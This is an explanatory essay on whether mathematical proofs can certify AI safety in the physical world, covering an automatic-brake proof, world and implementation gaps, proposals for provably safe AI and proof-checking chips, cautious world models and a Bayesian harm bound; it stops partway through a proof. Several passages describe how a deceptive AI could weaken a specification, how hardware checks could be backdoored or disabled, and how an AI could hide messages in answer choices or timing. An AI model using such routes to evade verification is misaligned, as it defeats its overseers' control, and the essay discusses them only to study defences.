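# Can mathematical proofs show that an AI design is safe in the physical world?

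## What a safety proof says and where physical facts enter

Formal verification means proving, usually with a machine check, that a mathematical description of a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, cryptographic software and the controllers of cars, robots and aircraft. Some AI researchers want to extend it to AI systems, so that developers would have to support safety claims with proofs as well as tests. They argue that tests alone miss problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. Users got round its safeguards within a day of its release, though OpenAI had evaluated it for several months. Proofs have a different limitation, which is that they concern mathematical objects, while harm happens in the physical world of roads, chips and people, which we know only by observation.

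A proof is a finite chain of statements. Each statement either is a premise, which the reader accepts at the outset, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, if an even number is defined as twice a whole number, then the sum of any two even numbers is even, because 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). This one equation proves the result for infinitely many sums. Formal verification applies the same method to machines. A test runs a robot at one top speed, say 2 m/s, in a handful of rooms, whereas a proof can cover every speed up to any limit and every position of an obstacle. A program called a theorem prover checks each step of the proof.

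A safety proof always establishes a statement of the form "if assumptions A hold, the system meets specification S". The specification is the requirement written in a formal language. The assumptions include a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues make this condition part of their definition, which requires a certificate that an AI system satisfies its specification relative to the world model. Some of the assumptions are physical assumptions, meaning that only observation can support them. If one of these is false, the "if … then" statement is still true, but it no longer establishes whether the system is safe.

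### An automatic brake

Automatic emergency braking is a good example because the mathematics fits on a page and the device is widely used. Carmakers now install it in nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from the American road safety institute IIHS.

Take a car that drives in a straight line at speed v towards a fixed obstacle. Its controller measures the gap to the obstacle at least once every t seconds. Full braking slows the car by at least b metres per second, every second. The controller follows one rule: if the gap is larger than

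v·t + v²/(2b)

the car may hold its speed until the next measurement, and otherwise it brakes fully until it stands still. The term v·t is the distance that the car covers before the controller can react. The other term is the braking distance. Slowing from v to zero at the rate b takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which comes to v²/(2b) metres.

The specification is that the gap never shrinks to zero. The proof shows, by checking the only two possible cases, that if the gap starts out larger than v²/(2b), it always stays larger.

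- While the car holds its speed, it covers at most v·t before the next measurement. The gap exceeded v·t + v²/(2b) at the last one, so more than v²/(2b) is left.
- While the car brakes, each metre travelled takes one metre off the gap. Each metre also lowers v² by at least 2b, and so lowers v²/(2b) by at least one metre. The gap was the larger of the two quantities and it remains the larger.

Since v²/(2b) is never negative, the gap is always above zero and the car never touches the obstacle. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general theorem, for a robot that can also speed up and steer along curves. The proof uses KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. When the robot's maximum acceleration is set to zero, the theorem's required distance reduces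 to the formula above.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of at least 8 m/s², the car needs 15 m to react and 56.25 m to brake, or 71.25 m in all. If the road is icy and allows only 2 m/s², the braking distance grows to 225 m and the total to 240 m. A car 72 m from the obstacle will hold its speed for another half second, as the rule permits, then brake as hard as it can and hit the obstacle at about 26 m/s.

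The proof's logic is valid on ice as well as on asphalt. The guarantee fails on ice because the words "at least 2b" in the braking case depend on a fact about the road. If b is set to 8 but the real braking is 2, each metre travelled lowers v²/(2b) by only a quarter of a metre, and the gap closes before the car stops.

### Why mathematics cannot supply the premises

The number 8 doesn't follow from algebra or Newton's laws. We can use the laws of motion to calculate a stopping distance from a friction coefficient, but somebody has to measure the coefficient. Karyotakis, Yang and colleagues measured it by braking test cars as hard as possible on several surfaces (*Experimental Study on Road Friction Variation and Stopping Distance Uncertainty*, 2022). Accident investigators have customarily used a coefficient of 0.10 for ice, although *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) reports large variation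 between tests. The last two columns below apply the braking formula to these values, assuming that friction measured at 60 km/h or less also holds at 108 km/h.

| Surface | Friction coefficient | Braking (m/s²) | Distance needed at 30 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet asphalt | 1.02–1.03 | 10.0–10.1 | 60 |
| Premise of the proof | 0.82 | 8.0 | 71 |
| Packed snow | 0.33–0.44 | 3.2–4.3 | 119–154 |
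| Basalt test track | 0.19–0.21 | 1.9–2.1 | 233–256 |
| Ice, customary figure | 0.10 | 1.0 | 474 |

The premise holds comfortably on wet asphalt but fails on more slippery surfaces. An engineer could choose a smaller b, and the proof would still hold, since it works for any positive value. But a car that assumed the usual figure for ice would begin to brake nearly half a kilometre from every obstacle, all year round. The choice of b is therefore a judgement about roads and about how much caution drivers will tolerate. Mitsch and colleagues also leave this choice open, since b can stand for either the minimum specification of the robot's brakes or the braking that the current terrain allows.

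Measuring the road while driving helps but does not remove the assumption. Karyotakis and colleagues note that emergency braking functions commonly assume the friction ahead equals the latest estimate, which comes from road the car has already covered. On one prepared stretch of packed snow, they found that the average friction coefficient for one type of tyre fell from 0.40 in one area to 0.33 in another.

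Transistors raise the same problem. seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware), has one of the best-known correctness proofs. *What the Proofs Assume*, a page published by seL4's makers, lists the assumptions behind that proof. One is that the hardware works to its specification, within its operating conditions, and that nobody has tampered with it. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The page concludes that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to validate them by means other than proof.

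People are even harder to describe formally. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that we can specify little about actual human behaviour in formal terms, and prove even less. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes the usual workaround, which is to state what the machine will do given what its operators do. The theorem then covers internal events, such as the voltage on a wire, and not what people care about, which is whether a missile launches only in response to a real attack. The brake presents a similar difficulty if it relies on warning the driver. The American federal standard for automatic brakes, which does not bind carmakers yet, includes tests in which pedal braking starts 1.0 second after the warning, give or take 0.1 second. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes a second longer adds 30 m to the stopping distance.

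Tests have premises too. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* specifies dry, uniform paving with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, temperatures between 0 and 40 °C, and no rain or snow. A car can pass every one of these tests and still slide into a stationary lorry on an icy road. The proof at least states its 8 m/s² premise explicitly, so a critic can find it and object.

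An explicit assumption can still make a safety proof misleading. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes models whose assumptions guarantee safety regardless of what the controller does. For example, if the premises restrict an automated vehicle so tightly that it can only brake, a prover will accept a faulty controller as safe. Machine checking does not catch this problem, because every step of the proof is valid.

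### Gaps and errors

The icy road is an example of the world gap, which is any way the specification and world model differ from real safety and the real surroundings. The implementation gap is any way the software and hardware that run differ from the design that a proof describes. Writers on formal methods also call these the "world-spec gap" and the "spec-implementation gap". A crash can come from either gap or from a mistake in the proof itself, and the remedies have little in common.

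An implementation gap can cause a crash even on a dry road, where the brakes do deliver 8 m/s². If a programmer omits the term v·t when coding the proved rule, the car holds its speed until it is 56.25 m from the obstacle, may travel another 15 m before the next measurement, and then has as little as 41.25 m in which to brake. It hits the obstacle at up to 15.5 m/s. The proof is valid and its premises about the road and the brakes are true, but the car is running a different rule. Proofs about the code as well as the design can close this kind of gap, at least down to the hardware.

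More proof of the same sort would have done nothing about the ice. It would not have helped at Thule in Greenland either. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station there reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Smith opens his paper with this case. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the station's designers had not foreseen. The officers assessing the alarm discounted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. A program proved correct against a model of the sky without a moon would have raised the same alarm.

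A world gap can also lie in the specification. The brake's requirement covers only the obstacle in front, so a car that stops in time but is hit from behind by a lorry still meets it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, and adds that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

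The modeller chooses where to draw the line between the two gaps. Worn brake pads belong to the implementation gap if the proof describes the brakes as part of the design, and to the world gap if it treats braking force as a given feature of the surroundings, but somebody has to inspect the pads in both cases.

A proof can also contain a mistake. If an algebra error had given the braking distance as v²/(4b), the car would crash on a dry road even with perfect software and every premise true. Published proofs do contain such errors. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, cites a digital signature scheme that its designers published in 2007 with a proof of security. Other cryptographers easily broke it two years later. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that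 nobody had noticed. Machine checking is a strong defence against such errors, because computers can easily check long chains of small steps. The seL4 developers advise anyone who worries about their proof to worry about its assumptions, which they consider much more likely to cause problems.

### What the views disagree about

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that safety proofs are conditional on their assumptions, and people seldom dispute a proof's validity once a machine has checked it. They disagree about whether the assumptions are true of the world, and whether a proof is worth more than the same effort spent on testing, monitoring or simpler design. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the assumptions are easier to check, and less likely to fail, than the claim that the system is safe.

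For the brake, the proof's premises are fairly clearly easier to check than the claim that the car is safe. Nobody knows how to inspect that claim directly, but a technician can test in an afternoon whether full braking gives at least 8 m/s² on this road. Finding out that it doesn't in winter is useful in itself. The same is true of seL4, whose developers could replace trust in many thousands of lines of code with a short list of specific premises. An AI system that acts through markets, laboratories or conversation is a much harder case. The brake proof needed a handful of facts about a road, a car and an obstacle, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification. A premise about everything that people might do in response to a capable AI may be no easier to check than the safety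 claim it is meant to support.

Advocates of proving safety from the laws of physics argue that physical law is the one premise that even a far more intelligent adversary cannot break, so proofs should be based on it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving safety against a cautious model of the world, one that allows at least everything the real system can do, and would accept a bound on the probability of harm where certainty is out of reach. Others, including MIRI, hold that proofs can justify more confidence in a design but cannot certify its effects. The most sceptical view, in line with Smith, is that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine does, because a proof connects a program to a model but does not show that the model matches the world.

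## The view that safety can be proved from the laws of physics

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research argue that mathematical proof is the only dependable way to control an AI more intelligent than the people who built it. They reason that a bug that shows up once in a billion uses hardly matters in most products, but a hostile AI, or a criminal using AI, can search for the inputs that trigger it. Testing can reveal such a bug but cannot rule it out unless every input is tested.

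Proofs do not have this weakness, because no amount of intelligence can get around them. For example, no AI will ever find two even numbers with an odd sum, however long it searches. Tegmark and Omohundro want harmful actions to be impossible in the same way. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that he used "provable" to mean that the harm would be impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break, rather than that a judge could be persuaded.

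One of their first examples of a safety requirement is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This is easy to write down, so they propose to begin with requirements like it rather than "don't harm humans", which nobody yet knows how to formalise. But the requirement doesn't ensure that the credentials are hard to guess. By their account, the code that guarded American nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years. A launch computer could be proved to reject every wrong code and still accept that one from anyone who guessed it.

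### Checking a proof from an untrusted AI

Proofs about large programs take people years to write and are too long for most people to read, so Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to write them. People do not need to trust the AI, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A person writes the specification, the AI returns a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small checker goes through the proof line by line. The checker rejects false proofs, so a deceptive AI gains nothing by submitting one. One checker, for a proof language called Metamath, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

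Finding the proof means searching through strings of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If each step offers two choices, there are about a trillion candidate proofs of 40 steps. An AI that guesses a useful halfway result can instead look for two proofs of 20 steps, which have about two million candidates in total. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to become good at such guesses.

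Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, reported that when people wrote the program and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A failed attempt does little harm because it leaves the user with no verified program rather than a faulty one. Tegmark's group was also verifying the messaging app Signal. The success rates are already a year old and cover only software.

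The specification is a weaker point than the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the program and the proof but never the checker. Humans would stay in control of the specification, though AI would help make sure that it leaves nothing out. A deceptive AI would do better to weaken the specification than to forge a proof, because the checker would accept a valid proof that the program meets the weakened specification.

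They also expect that the verified programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would do the learning, and other AI tools would translate the result into ordinary code. Tegmark described a small success in his 2023 talk. His team trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into Python, and then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition has an exact one-line definition, but nobody has a comparable definition of a good translation or sound medical advice, so it is unclear what a proof about a program for these tasks would establish. Tegmark conjectured in 2025 that more intelligent networks will be able to turn more of their knowledge into code.

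### A chip that checks before it runs

Verified software protects nobody if an attacker can run different software on the same chip. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore extend the idea to hardware. By a "provable contract" they mean a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking, before an action takes place, that the action meets a formal specification. They suggest such contracts for drones, robots and DNA synthesisers as well as for the chips that run AI. Put together, their proposals for AI chips would work roughly like this:

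1. A regulator approves a project and sends it digital tokens. Each token carries the regulator's cryptographic signature and expires after, say, an hour.
2. The developer loads a program onto the chip, along with a proof that the program meets the regulator's specification.
3. A checker inside the chip goes through the proof. If any step fails, the program does not start.
4. The chip checks the signature on the current token and compares the expiry time with its own clock. Without a valid token it stops.
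5. Sensors monitor temperature, electric fields, acceleration and pressure. At any sign of tampering the chip erases its cryptographic keys, and from then on it cannot run anything.

If the regulator stops issuing tokens, every chip in the scheme goes idle within the hour.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare the result to a law of nature, saying the chip could no more run unapproved code than our universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. The comparison only partly holds. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion in any arrangement of matter, but they permit both a chip that checks proofs and the same chip after somebody has cut the connection between the checker and the processor. The laws prevent the chip from running unapproved code only while its parts stay in the right arrangement, which an adversary may be able to change.

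The two authors acknowledge this and list tamper detection as an unsolved problem. They want proofs that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. They also cite a backdoor that an attacker can build into the chip itself, using a hidden capacitor. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until the backdoor opens. The sensors in step 5 would not detect this, because nobody tampers with the finished chip. The proposed remedy is to protect the factory and the supply chain as well, which requires physical assumptions about more places. Because the sensors trigger the erasure of keys, an attacker who cannot get into a chip may still be able to disable it by setting them off.

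### How far known physics reaches

A proof about physical hardware needs a world model, and Omohundro thinks that physicists have already supplied its foundation. In online comments from 2024, he wrote that we have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws of physics. He relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who makes a more careful version of the case in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Carroll combines the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, with Einstein's general relativity and calls the result the Core Theory. It is an effective field theory, which means that its own mathematics specifies the range of energies where it should be accurate. Carroll argues that once experiments have confirmed such a theory within some range, we can be confident that it will continue to hold there. Unknown particles may well exist,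 but experiments would already have found any that noticeably affected everyday matter.

This range extends to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, a unit used for the energies of single particles. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, roughly ten billion times below the limit. Cosmic rays sometimes exceed it, and one observatory detected 27 of them above 5.7 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts between 2004 and 2007. Omohundro argues that an adversary could hardly produce such particles on purpose, since the most powerful accelerator needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets to reach 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts.

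Carroll's claim is too narrow to support a safety proof. He presents it as grounds for confidence, not as a proof, and he does not claim that we understand higher levels such as materials or living cells. Engineers design brakes using models of friction, elasticity and circuits, because solving the equations of the Core Theory for a brake is far beyond what anyone can compute.

Some participants in the debate where Omohundro made his comments argued that those higher-level models follow from the fundamental ones in a series of steps with known errors. Particle physics reduces approximately to nuclei, electrons and light, these reduce to chemistry, and chemistry reduces to the mechanics of solids and fluids. At each step physicists know what they are leaving out, and they can add it back to check its effect. For example, they leave gravity between molecules out of calculations about freezing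 water because they know it is far too weak to matter.

Sceptics replied that the steps are much less orderly. A model of optical fibre makes different simplifications from a model of friction, and people usually find the right ones by observing how the material behaves. The sceptics argued that someone who knew the Core Theory perfectly but had never seen ice would have no idea in practice how water freezes under high pressure, or which crystal forms it takes. One defender of the physics then narrowed the claim, saying that an imaginary computer of unlimited power, with the Standard Model and no other data, would calculate the right freezing point. The same person thought the sceptics were probably right about formal verification.

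That concession matters more for safety proofs than the original disagreement, because a proof has to start from premises that somebody can write down and use now. Nobody can get the braking rate b from a computer that nobody can build.

Omohundro's better reply is that a proof does not need to simulate anything. His example is a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation m·d²x/dt² = −k·x, where m is the mass, x the distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. It follows that the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed, never changes. Since ½mv² is never negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, so the weight never gets further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, that is 10 centimetres. The bound takes one line to prove, but it requires a measured value of k and a spring that obeys the equation.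 A worn spring may not, and anyone who pushes the weight can add energy.

Omohundro accepts that an adversary can exploit physical effects below the level that a model describes. He cites Rowhammer, in which an attacker repeatedly accesses certain cells of computer memory to flip bits in nearby cells, and can use this to extract cryptographic keys. Rowhammer is consistent with the Core Theory but violates the higher-level premise that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Omohundro would model the electrical behaviour of memory formally and then have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous access patterns. That may well work for Rowhammer, which engineers already know about, but it gives less protection against similar attacks that nobody has discovered.

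### Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from logic that proof is the only path to safety. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of them, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

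The theorem does imply that if S has no proof from the axioms, some structure satisfies the axioms and violates S. But that structure need not be the machine in question. Suppose the axioms for the automatic brake state only that b is greater than zero. No proof can then show that the car stops within 72 m from 30 m/s, because the axioms allow for ice. On a road where b is always 10 m/s², however, the car stops in 60 m, so it never violates the property, even though the property has no proof from these axioms. The opposite case, in which the property is proved but the car crashes on an icy road, is more dangerous.

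More detailed axioms do not remove the problem entirely. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some truths of arithmetic without a proof. For example, a door's controller could search for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and open the door only if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the door will never open, but nobody can prove this from ZFC. The completeness theorem still applies, because the axioms also hold in some strange structures with infinitely large "numbers", one of which encodes a contradiction that no real search would ever reach.

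Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this difficulty by pointing out that real computers have only finitely many states. Given a complete description of a finite machine, we could in principle list every state it can reach, and if none is harmful, the list is a proof of safety. This argument is correct and does not need Gödel. The list would be far too long to write out, since one gigabyte of memory has about 10 to the power of 2.6 billion possible states, but a clever proof can often cover them all at once. More importantly, the list describes the machine as its designers pictured it, so a complete list of what a memory chip can do as a digital device would not include Rowhammer.

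Designers who cannot find a proof therefore have a reason to look for a flaw, but there may not be one. Others who fear superintelligence do not require proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle.

### Starting with simpler machines

Critics of verification sometimes cite the halting problem, the fact that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Omohundro replies that engineers do not have to verify every possible program, because they can choose designs that lend themselves to proof and refuse to deploy the rest. They can do the same with physical devices, and a proof about a simple mechanism needs fewer premises than a proof about a complicated one.

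Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes hardware limits on the speed, force and reach of AI-controlled machines, which would hold whatever the software did. The limits are modelled on a circuit breaker, which trips when the current gets too high. A similar limit would help the automatic brake. At 30 m/s the car needs 474 m to stop on ice, but a mechanical governor that held it to 10 m/s would cut this to 56 m, short enough for the designer to assume ice all year round.

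Young bases the case for hardware limits on two arguments about software. One is that no specification fully captures a concept like harm. Let O be whether an action is actually harmful, and let I be what the specification records about it. The information in I about O is H(O) − H(O|I), where H(O) is the initial uncertainty about harm and H(O|I) is the uncertainty left after consulting the specification. If any uncertainty is left, the specification is incomplete. The algebra is sound, but the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that some uncertainty always remains.

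The other argument concerns an AI that checks whether it has interpreted its instructions consistently. Young proves that even a simplified version of this task is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Tegmark and Omohundro would reduce this problem by making the AI supply the solution, because a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check.

A limit on force avoids both difficulties, because it can be stated without referring to harm and does not depend on how an AI interprets anything. For the same reason, it guarantees less. A robot arm too weak to break a bone can still press the wrong button, and the limit does not apply to a chatbot, which has no body. Young's proposal is also still a conceptual framework, and it leaves modelling the control circuits of existing robots to later work.

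A mechanical lock may be the fairest small test of whether anyone can prove security from physics, since it has few parts and only has to stay shut without the key. In their August 2024 online essay *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a lock along with a proof that nobody can pick it. Many front doors open if a burglar inserts a specially filed "bump key" and taps it with a mallet. Omohundro proposes separating the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks the pattern, so that an attacker at the keyhole can learn nothing about the correct key. A reader asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro answered that any security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers, and that the most critical infrastructure should withstand any agent that obeys the laws of physics.

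The essay led to a bet in which Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubted that anyone would succeed, staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a supporter of the approach. The supporter loses unless a formally verified lock design and three working copies exist by the end of 2026. If they do, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the locks. The supporter later lowered their estimate of the chance of success to under 10%, because no relevant project had started after six months.

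## The view that safety can be proved against a cautious model of the world

Engineers who cannot derive a machine's behaviour from the laws of physics can still write a model that errs on the side of caution and prove that the machine is safe in that model. This idea is central to guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues named in a 2024 paper. Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote the paper, and their proposal for physics-based proofs is a very ambitious member of the family.

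The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier checks the AI against the other two and issues a certificate, such as a proof. Ideally, the specification encodes risk levels that society has chosen through deliberation.

The definition doesn't restrict how the AI reaches its decisions. A large neural network can propose an action, which goes ahead only if the verifier approves it. Advocates call this arrangement a gatekeeper. They don't have to prove anything about the network's inner workings, but the safety guarantee then depends entirely on the world model and the specification.

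A specification can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can formally define which camera images show a pedestrian, but a carmaker can still require that the car never touch a pedestrian. Safety is much harder to specify for a chatbot, because whether its advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could use a simpler proxy for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the proxy may stop matching real harm once a capable AI optimises against it.

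### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column below applies their scale to the automatic brake.

| Level | World model | What a brake designer would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | Records of past braking |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts stopping distances |
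| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, which people can test against established science | Learned models of friction, compared with textbook ones |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | A friction model that tyre engineers have checked in full |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A friction model derived from physics |
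| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the road |

Tegmark and Omohundro aim for level 4. A level 5 guarantee holds whatever the road is like, so it cannot be a guarantee about the road. For example, it may be true in every possible world that the controller orders full braking whenever its sensor reads 71.25 m or less, including icy worlds where the car then hits the obstacle.

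A single system can combine strict models of its own sensors with looser models of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write accurate enough models of the world economy, ecosystems and human users by hand, and expect AI to write them or learn them from data.

### Sound overapproximation

A model is a sound overapproximation if it allows at least everything the real system can do. Let R(s, a) be the set of states that can follow in reality when the system takes action a in state s, and let M(s, a) be the set the model allows. The model is sound if R(s, a) is contained in M(s, a) for every s and a. If the verifier shows that no sequence of steps in a sound model leads to a harmful state, then no real sequence does either, because the model allows every real sequence.

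The brake proof already works like this. It assumes only that full braking gives at least 8 m/s², which is sound on a dry road, where the real value is 10, but not on ice unless the designer lowers b and accepts a gap of nearly half a kilometre.

Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, defended the approach in an online essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 49. She argues that critics confuse accuracy with exactness, and that a safety guarantee needs only accuracy.

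But a model that allows anything to happen is also accurate in this sense, and it is useless because no machine is safe in it. It is hard to find a model that allows for what actually happens but rules out enough that some useful action is still provably safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the provable lock, was at the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he called it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible. That is too sweeping, because the brake has one and engineers have long written usable models for aircraft controllers, but it is fairer when applied to an AI that acts in the world at large.

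One of Ammann's own examples shows that a model can be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hardest to simulate, so the developers approximated it with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as Ammann notes, nobody has certified how far the springs can deviate from real rubber. If they are wrong, the robot loses a point, whereas a safety proof would need a limit on how wrong they can be.

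### Covering people without predicting them

Dalrymple and colleagues say that an interpretable model that accurately predicted human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI. They instead propose a nondeterministic model, which specifies a set of behaviours that a person might show without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to establish safety for every behaviour in the set.

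Suppose that the obstacle ahead of the car is a pedestrian, who may stand still or move towards the car at any speed up to u. The car needs t + v/b seconds to react and stop, and in that time the pedestrian covers at most u·(t + v/b) metres. The safe gap becomes

v·t + v²/(2b) + u·(t + v/b)

At 30 m/s, with the earlier values for the brake and a limit of 3 m/s for the pedestrian, the last term adds 12.75 m and the total is 84 m. The proof doesn't depend on why people walk into roads, but it does assume that the pedestrian stays below 3 m/s, and someone running for a bus may go faster. A limit of 10 m/s, which covers nearly everybody, would raise the last term to 42.5 m.

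This kind of caution severely limits speed when people can enter the road from the side. At 50 km/h on a dry street, the same car needs about 19 m to stop. If the model allows anyone on the pavement to step out at any moment, the car cannot maintain that speed with a person standing beside the next 19 m of road. In a town centre it would hardly move. To let the car drive normally, the designer has to exclude some things pedestrians might do, and each exclusion is a prediction about people.

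Conversation is even harder. A reader of Ammann's essay asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like, since a capable AI might manipulate the people it talks to. The essay suggests limiting how much the AI can communicate. An AI that chooses among many correct answers can hide a message in its choice. If the AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence.

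Another commenter said this implies a model of people in which no message of fewer than N bits can harm anyone. Nobody knows a good value for N, and the AI might also pass on information through the time it takes to answer. Very few questions that people ask a chatbot have a provably unique answer. Ammann does not recommend the approach for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks it suits power grids, supply chains and other fields that scientists understand well.

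### Proofs, bounds and estimates

Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, thought advocates were promising failure rates of zero. Ammann replies that there are several kinds of guarantee and that most of them are weaker than that.

A yes-or-no proof shows that something always or never happens in the model. The brake proof is one example, and a proof that two parts of a machine never run at the same time would be another.

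A proved bound is an upper limit on the probability of harm. One way to prove one is to find a risk score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and on average never rises from one step to the next, whatever the people in the model do. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. If it starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at most 1%. This is because, if the score is frozen when harm first occurs, its average over all runs is still at most 0.01. Every harmful run has a score of at least 1 and no run has a negative score, so at most one run in a hundred can be harmful.

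An asymptotic guarantee is much weaker, because it establishes only that an estimate will approach the correct value if the computer runs for long enough. Suppose one trip in 10,000 involves ice, and a program estimates the risk of a crash by simulating random trips. After 1,000 trips, there is a 90% chance that it has not yet simulated an icy one, and it may then estimate the risk as zero. Dalrymple and colleagues allow asymptotic guarantees in their definition, but say a strong guarantee needs a proved bound, or at least a proved rate at which the estimate improves.

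### What if the model is wrong?

Even a yes-or-no proof holds only in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for taking this into account. Suppose that somebody has proved a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, to be safe for n steps, and that the model errs with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the model is right at any one step is then at least 1 − ε, and the probability that it is right at every step is at least

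(1 − ε)ⁿ

The proof applies as long as the model is right, so the policy is safe with at least this probability. Over a million steps, the lower bound is about 0.37 if ε is one in a million and about 0.999 if ε is one in a billion. A brake that measures the gap twice a second takes a million steps in less than six days of continuous driving. In a year of continuous driving it takes 63 million steps, which lowers the bound to about 0.94 if ε is one in a billion.

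The real chance of safety may be higher, since many modelling errors do no harm. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. For example, a model might fail exactly once in every run of a million steps, at a random step. Its chance of failing at any one step is one in a million, yet every run contains an error. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed chance of safety drops to 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

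The formula also takes ε as given, but someone has to estimate it from observation, and it may rise if a capable AI looks for the model's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping n small by approving an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This lowers the risk for each period, but the risk still builds up over a year of renewals unless people correct the model along the way.

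### A bound that allows for many theories

A verifier can also allow for doubt about the model by considering many models at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member has the correct one. A majority vote might overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of risk can never be below the correct one. Blocking every action that the most worried member considers too dangerous therefore also blocks every action that is too dangerous under the correct theory.

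With a long list of theories, this rule would block every action because of the most far-fetched one. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its plausibility, using Bayes' rule. The probability P(τ|D) of a theory τ after seeing data D is proportional to its initial probability times the probability of D under τ. Let f(τ) be the chance of harm from a proposed action according to τ. The verifier finds the theory with the largest P(τ|D)·f(τ), which the paper calls the "cautious" theory, and uses that theory's estimate of the chance of harm. If this estimate is too high, the system rejects the action.

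The theorem states that after enough data the cautious theory never underestimates the true chance of harm. Call the true theory τ* and the cautious one τ′. The proof takes three steps:

1. As data accumulate, the true theory becomes the most probable one and stays so. From then on, P(τ′|D) ≤ P(τ*|D).
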